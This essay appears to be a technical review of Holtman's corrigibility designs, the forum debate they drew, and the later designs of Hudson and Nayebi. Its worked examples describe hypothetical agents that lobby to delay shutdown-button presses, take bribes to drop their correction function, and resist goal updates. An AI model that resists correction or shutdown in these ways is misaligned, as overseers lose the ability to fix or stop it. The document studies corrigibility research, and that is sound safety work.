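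Holtman therefore changes the imagined future with a revised correction function, f_cT. It leaves R in the core of both imagined agents and changes only how they interpret it, so that one treats R as R'_N and the other treats it as R_S. A device that inspected either core would find R. The proof then no longer needs C2 or C3, only the assumption that the agent preserves its reward function.

The revision appears to weaken the protection of R_S, however. Holtman's proof of that protection is for f_c, and f_cT starts from whatever function is actually in the core. The rule for reading R as R_S applies only to R itself. If a fault has changed the petrol reward, both imagined agents follow the faulty function and build petrol cars. The total at the press is then

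−200 + 200 − (−200) = 200,

the same as without the fault. As the formula stands, the agent would not give up one car to prevent it. This does not contradict the proof for f_cT, which assumes that the function is preserved, but it removes a reason to expect the assumption to hold. Computing g_c from the function in the core as well should restore the incentive, since the faulty agent's R_S score of −200 is well below 5.

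### Hostile worlds

An incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour does not help an agent that cannot defend itself. Holtman imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that enters the agent's computing core and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. No agent can be corrigible in a world with such an animal.

His other animal, the Bribal Cat, offers the agent new petrol cars just before step 3 if it will replace f_c with zero. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press. Six cars are enough because the successor scores only slightly lower under the agent's present reward function. It still switches to electric cars after the press, and mainly loses a few cars through lobbying. The agent protects its correction function only to the extent that losing it would lower its own score, not for the sake of the people who want to press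 the button.

The agent also foresees the offer and prepares for it. At a lobbying power of 1.5, it spends the first two steps bringing the button press forward, so that the successor has little chance to delay it. Holtman finds it encouraging that an agent facing a successful attack tries to make its corrupted successor serve the original function. He leaves open whether a clever attacker could exploit these preparations and suggests that designers could also reward the agent for raising an alarm.

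A further penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the Cat's price to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns against setting such a penalty too high, because the agent might divert large resources to guarding its core against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. If an attacker threatened to alter its reward function unless it handed over two cars, worth 4 points, it would comply even if the threat had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real.

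## The debate over what the result shows, and the designs that followed

Holtman's proofs concern an agent whose designers write a reward function and put it in the agent's core. A neural network instead gets its goals from training, which adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody writes down the goal that results. The first serious objection to the paper, raised within weeks of its release in August 2019, was based on this difference.

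### Whether training would preserve the indifference

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained models that pursue their own goals, raised the objection in the thread *New paper*. The researcher compared Holtman's correction function f_c to a penalty for bad behaviour. Designers have to make sure that such a penalty covers everything and decide how much performance to give up for it. The hardest part is training a model to always behave as the penalty requires. A model could score well throughout training without acquiring the indifference that the designers wrote into the score.

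Holtman agreed that nobody should assume the indifference would survive training intact. He expected it to help somewhat, but he preferred to add the safety layer to the finished agent. That is easy if the agent searches through possible plans and scores each one, because designers can change how it calculates the scores. He said it was unclear whether or how anyone could do this for a neural network. He suggested that training methods might aim to produce agents with an explicit search inside, since adding a safety layer to them could be easier.

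The objector replied that a trained model might be too opaque for this, and that without the layer it could act dangerously during training. Designers who knew how to make the model transparent might as well train it to be corrigible from the start. Holtman answered that he had in mind training in a virtual environment, and that training in the real world would need further safety measures. His answer addresses the danger during training but not the opacity.

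A year later, Holtman himself gave an example that supports the objection, in the comments on his announcement of a follow-up paper. A Q-learning agent learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring, and has no separate model of the world. Holtman wrote that even with the corrected reward function, such an agent would develop a drive to reverse updates to its goals, because that would return it to more familiar situations.

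The follow-up paper therefore uses machine learning only to predict what the world will do. A planner written by the designers combines these predictions with the corrected reward function. Holtman proves that, from the moment people switch it on, this agent is indifferent to who controls future updates, even if its predictions are still poor. The design could use a neural network to model the world, but it does not show how to correct a single network that turns observations directly into actions.

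### What counts as corrigible

Holtman thought that part of the 2019 disagreement was about words. He used "button-corrigibility" for the property in his own paper and the 2015 one. An agent with this property is indifferent to whether people change its goals through a special act, such as pressing a button. "Preference-learner-corrigibility", which he associated with a 2017 essay by Paul Christiano, describes an agent that learns what people want and accepts their feedback. Holtman wanted agents to have both, as separate safety layers. He worried that a preference learner might get everyone addicted to an extreme drug, which would make their wishes much easier to model. A stop button would let people intervene.

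The objector pointed out that an agent indifferent to its button could still influence people in other ways to get more reward. He or she preferred "myopic" agents, which care only about reward in the current episode. Holtman agreed that such influence was possible and said that the button was meant to let people correct bad influence once they noticed it. He thought myopia was useful in the short term but saw no way to ensure that a myopic agent's successors would be equally myopic.

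In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, said on the forum that he had not yet looked at Holtman's paper but would be very surprised if it lived up to its abstract. Alex Turner, who works on mathematical models of power-seeking, had read about six pages and agreed that the claims were very large. He objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible after proving only that it had a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner thought a corrigible agent also recognises that its goals may be flawed and defers to people for that reason, so indifference to the button would be necessary but not sufficient.

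Holtman replied that this description of his paper was broadly correct, and asked why anyone would expect more from a mathematical paper. He had taken five properties from the 2015 paper, added a sixth, and proved that his agent had them under stated conditions. Turner's complaint about the abstract still seems fair. Holtman first defines corrigibility in everyday terms, as not resisting authorised changes, and then promises a layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which sounds like a claim about real machines. Turner suggested reading it as a claim that the layer makes resistance significantly less likely, and Holtman said he had meant this. But the proofs alone cannot support even that claim, because they don't show how likely a real agent is to meet their conditions.

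Turner also asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its button could tell a human press from a falling rock. Holtman answered that it doesn't need to, because any press is supposed to stop it. He did not trust a learned detector to distinguish people from rocks in every emergency, and he accepted that a stray rock might occasionally stop the agent. This is a good answer for accidental presses, but it doesn't help when a person presses the button and no signal arrives. Designers still have to protect the physical connection by other means.

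Turner also doubted, more broadly, that anyone could get a very capable agent's model of the world to identify the right things. Holtman said that engineers routinely do this for simple signals, by testing a system under the conditions in which it will run and then keeping those conditions stable. Turner objected that people might not survive testing a very capable agent this way, and that nobody can keep the world's conditions stable. Holtman's example was a paperclip factory with physical barriers to keep the agent in, overseers ready to use a kill switch, and measures to keep out intruders and radically new technology. He advised against building agents that rebuild their entire reasoning system, which rules out some of the "arbitrarily advanced" agents in his abstract.

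### Penalties and residual risk

"Corrigibility" (2015) rejected penalties because an agent would look for loopholes in them, and called instead for an agent that never has an incentive to misbehave. Holtman makes a similar argument about manipulation. An agent that could upload its own reward function might gain infinite utility, so it would be strongly motivated to find loopholes in any penalty for manipulating people. Also, nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation. A camera might detect a robot restraining someone on the way to the controls, and Holtman would accept a penalty for that, but only as an extra layer of safety.

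The correction function f_c fits the aims of "Corrigibility" (2015), because it cancels the gain from changing the time of the button press and does not depend on recognising forbidden acts. The term g_c, which protects the agent's ability to shut down properly, is an ordinary penalty, so the 2015 paper's objection applies to it. The agent looks for the way to stay above the threshold that gives up the least utility, and it can stay above the threshold while building a small assembly line that nobody can stop. In the follow-up paper, Holtman extends this penalty to a large set of possible reward functions, so that a car factory, for example, would also stay able to make paperclips. This protects more of the agent's abilities, but the agent still looks for the way to avoid each penalty that gives up the least utility.

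Holtman defends the combination as normal safety engineering, where designers add several layers that fail in different ways and accept that some risk will remain. He told Turner that neither he nor anyone else had absolute guarantees to offer. The approach works well against accidents, since a worn brake does not make an alarm more likely to fail. It is less reassuring against an agent that searches for plans, because the search may find one that gets past every layer. f_c is therefore more important than the penalties, because it reduces the agent's motive to look for such a plan.

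### Updating the reward function repeatedly

The follow-up paper replaces the stop button with an input terminal, where authorised people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. In each step, Holtman's agent receives

i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i,

where i is the current uploaded function, which scores the change in the world from x to x′, and p is the function from the step before. V_p is the utility, scored by p, that an agent with p would achieve from the present state if its function never changed, and V_i is the same for i. Without an update, i and p are identical and the two values cancel. After an update, their difference compensates the agent, as f_c does.

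If people switch the car factory to electric cars and later change their minds, the agent accepts the second update as readily as the first. Holtman uses this case to point out that the layer makes the agent safer but does not protect people from their own bad decisions.

Holtman proves that the agent behaves the same way regardless of who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Despite this result, the agent still lobbies in the world where people attack a factory that ignores an update. In that world, V_p is the utility of an imagined agent that suffers the attack.

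In a factory that runs forever, this imagined agent would make petrol cars for three steps, lose its petrol equipment, and then make electric cars. If it doesn't lobby against the attack, its utility under the old reward function is

20 + 18 + 16.2 + 72.9 = 127.1.

This is also the real agent's total at the update. If the update comes one step later, the total is 20 + 0.9 × 127.1 = 134.39, a gain of 7.29. With a lobbying power of 0.5, the agent needs two lobbying actions to get that delay and loses about 4 points by taking them, so it lobbies.

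With a lobbying power of 1, the imagined agent could hold off the attack forever by lobbying in every step from the third onwards. Its utility would then be about 184, and delaying the update by a step would gain the real agent 1.6 points but lose it 2. This is why the lobbying stops in Holtman's simulation when the agent becomes more powerful.

In his announcement, *New paper*, Holtman explains that people's use of the terminal may be correlated with other events that the agent does care about. When the agent tries to influence those events, it may also change when people use the terminal. He hopes better correction terms can reduce this incentive, but the paper leaves open whether designers can remove it in all real cases.

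### Planning in an edited world

Holtman's 2021 paper on counterfactual planning describes how to build the same kind of agent without a correction term. The designers edit the agent's model of the world so that, in the model, the signal from the terminal never changes. The agent plans using this model, so in the factory it expects to make petrol cars forever, and lobbying would only mean making one car fewer. When people upload a new reward function, the agent makes a new plan in which that function is permanent.

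The agent wastes resources by installing new petrol equipment just before an update because no update happens in the edited world. But the edit does not solve the problem of the attack on the factory. If it alters only the signal, the people in the edited world can still use the terminal, see that nothing has changed, and attack, so the agent still has a reason to delay them.

Holtman came to recommend reading this paper first and said that people might not need the 2019 paper at all. The 2019 paper was later labelled "Holtman's neglected result", and someone on the forum asked for a technical summary of its 35 pages. One reader spent an hour or two on it and concluded that it did not solve corrigibility, partly because of a misunderstanding about g_c. Holtman said he could not fully blame the world for neglecting a paper with so much dense mathematics. He was more upset about the neglect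 of his two follow-ups, which he had written to be more accessible. He had largely stopped using the word "corrigibility" in his technical papers because people meant such different things by it, and this may have contributed to the neglect.

He also blamed the 2015 paper, which proves only that one design fails, for starting a "myth" that corrigibility is extremely hard. But he said that whether the problem was solved depended on what people meant by "corrigibility" and "solved", and that he might agree it was still open in some senses.

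### Two later designs

Two more recent designs also start from the 2015 requirements, but neither paper cites Holtman. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, but gives it a small bonus for agreeing to accept updates. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward. Apart from the bonus, the reward for each action is the long-run total the agent would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.

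Suppose the agent's best action is worth 100 points if no update takes effect, and disabling the update channel first would lower its score by 1 point. With a 0.5-point bonus for being willing to accept updates, taking the action and accepting updates scores 100.5, while refusing them scores 100. Disabling the channel scores at most 99.5. The agent therefore leaves the channel alone and accepts updates. It gets the bonus whether or not an update comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

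Hudson assumes that the agent's original goal does not reward refusing updates for its own sake, and that disrupting the channel leaves the agent worse off by that goal. Holtman needs a similar assumption about tampering with the button. Hudson proves that the agent's choices do not depend on whether updates would take effect. If the world also reacts the same way whatever the agent's goal is, she proves that the agent loses no performance before the first update. An extension covers new agents that the original agent creates, but designers must know in advance which actions would create incorrigible ones.

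The design appears to share two of Holtman's problems. The agent values each action as if it would refuse every update, so it would also invest in petrol equipment just before a switch to electric cars. And if people would attack a factory that refused an update, the agent would forecast that attack and so have a reason to stop them from sending the update.

Hudson's approach does more to address the 2019 objection about training. A neural network can learn the forecasts through an extra output, and every action that accepts updates earns the bonus during training. Hudson tested this in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but leave the authorised one working. Hudson's agent usually did both, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered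 an update to its goal. Hudson's agent stayed closest to the behaviour of one trained without updates. An agent given a large reward for being updated did nearly as well, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it to go and get updated. Hudson has not tested the method on large language models.

Nayebi's workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (January 2026) uses five separate scores instead of indifference. They are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh the four safety scores. It can act on its own, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or shut the agent down.

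For example, suppose deference has a weight of 73, truthfulness 42, low impact 41 and the task 1, with task rewards between −10 and 10. Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so the agent loses 146 points on deference if it acts alone. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points on truthfulness, low impact and the task, so it waits.

Nayebi proves that this agent meets four of the 2015 requirements in a single round. The remaining requirement, about sub-agents, involves several rounds, so he has every new agent inherit the same five scores. Telling the truth and avoiding side effects address some kinds of manipulation that Holtman's design does not. But the agent seeks approval for every action, which could make it slow and leaves much to its supervisor's judgement.

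His theorem for several rounds also allows for errors in learning and planning, but its condition is very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One margin is smaller than the weight on low impact, which is the smallest of the four. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so that the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Holtman's simulations use γ = 0.9. Even when the condition holds, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each additional round.

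Nayebi reports no experiments and says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. He also proves that if an attacker changes the agent's values, no general procedure can determine whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible, although people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.
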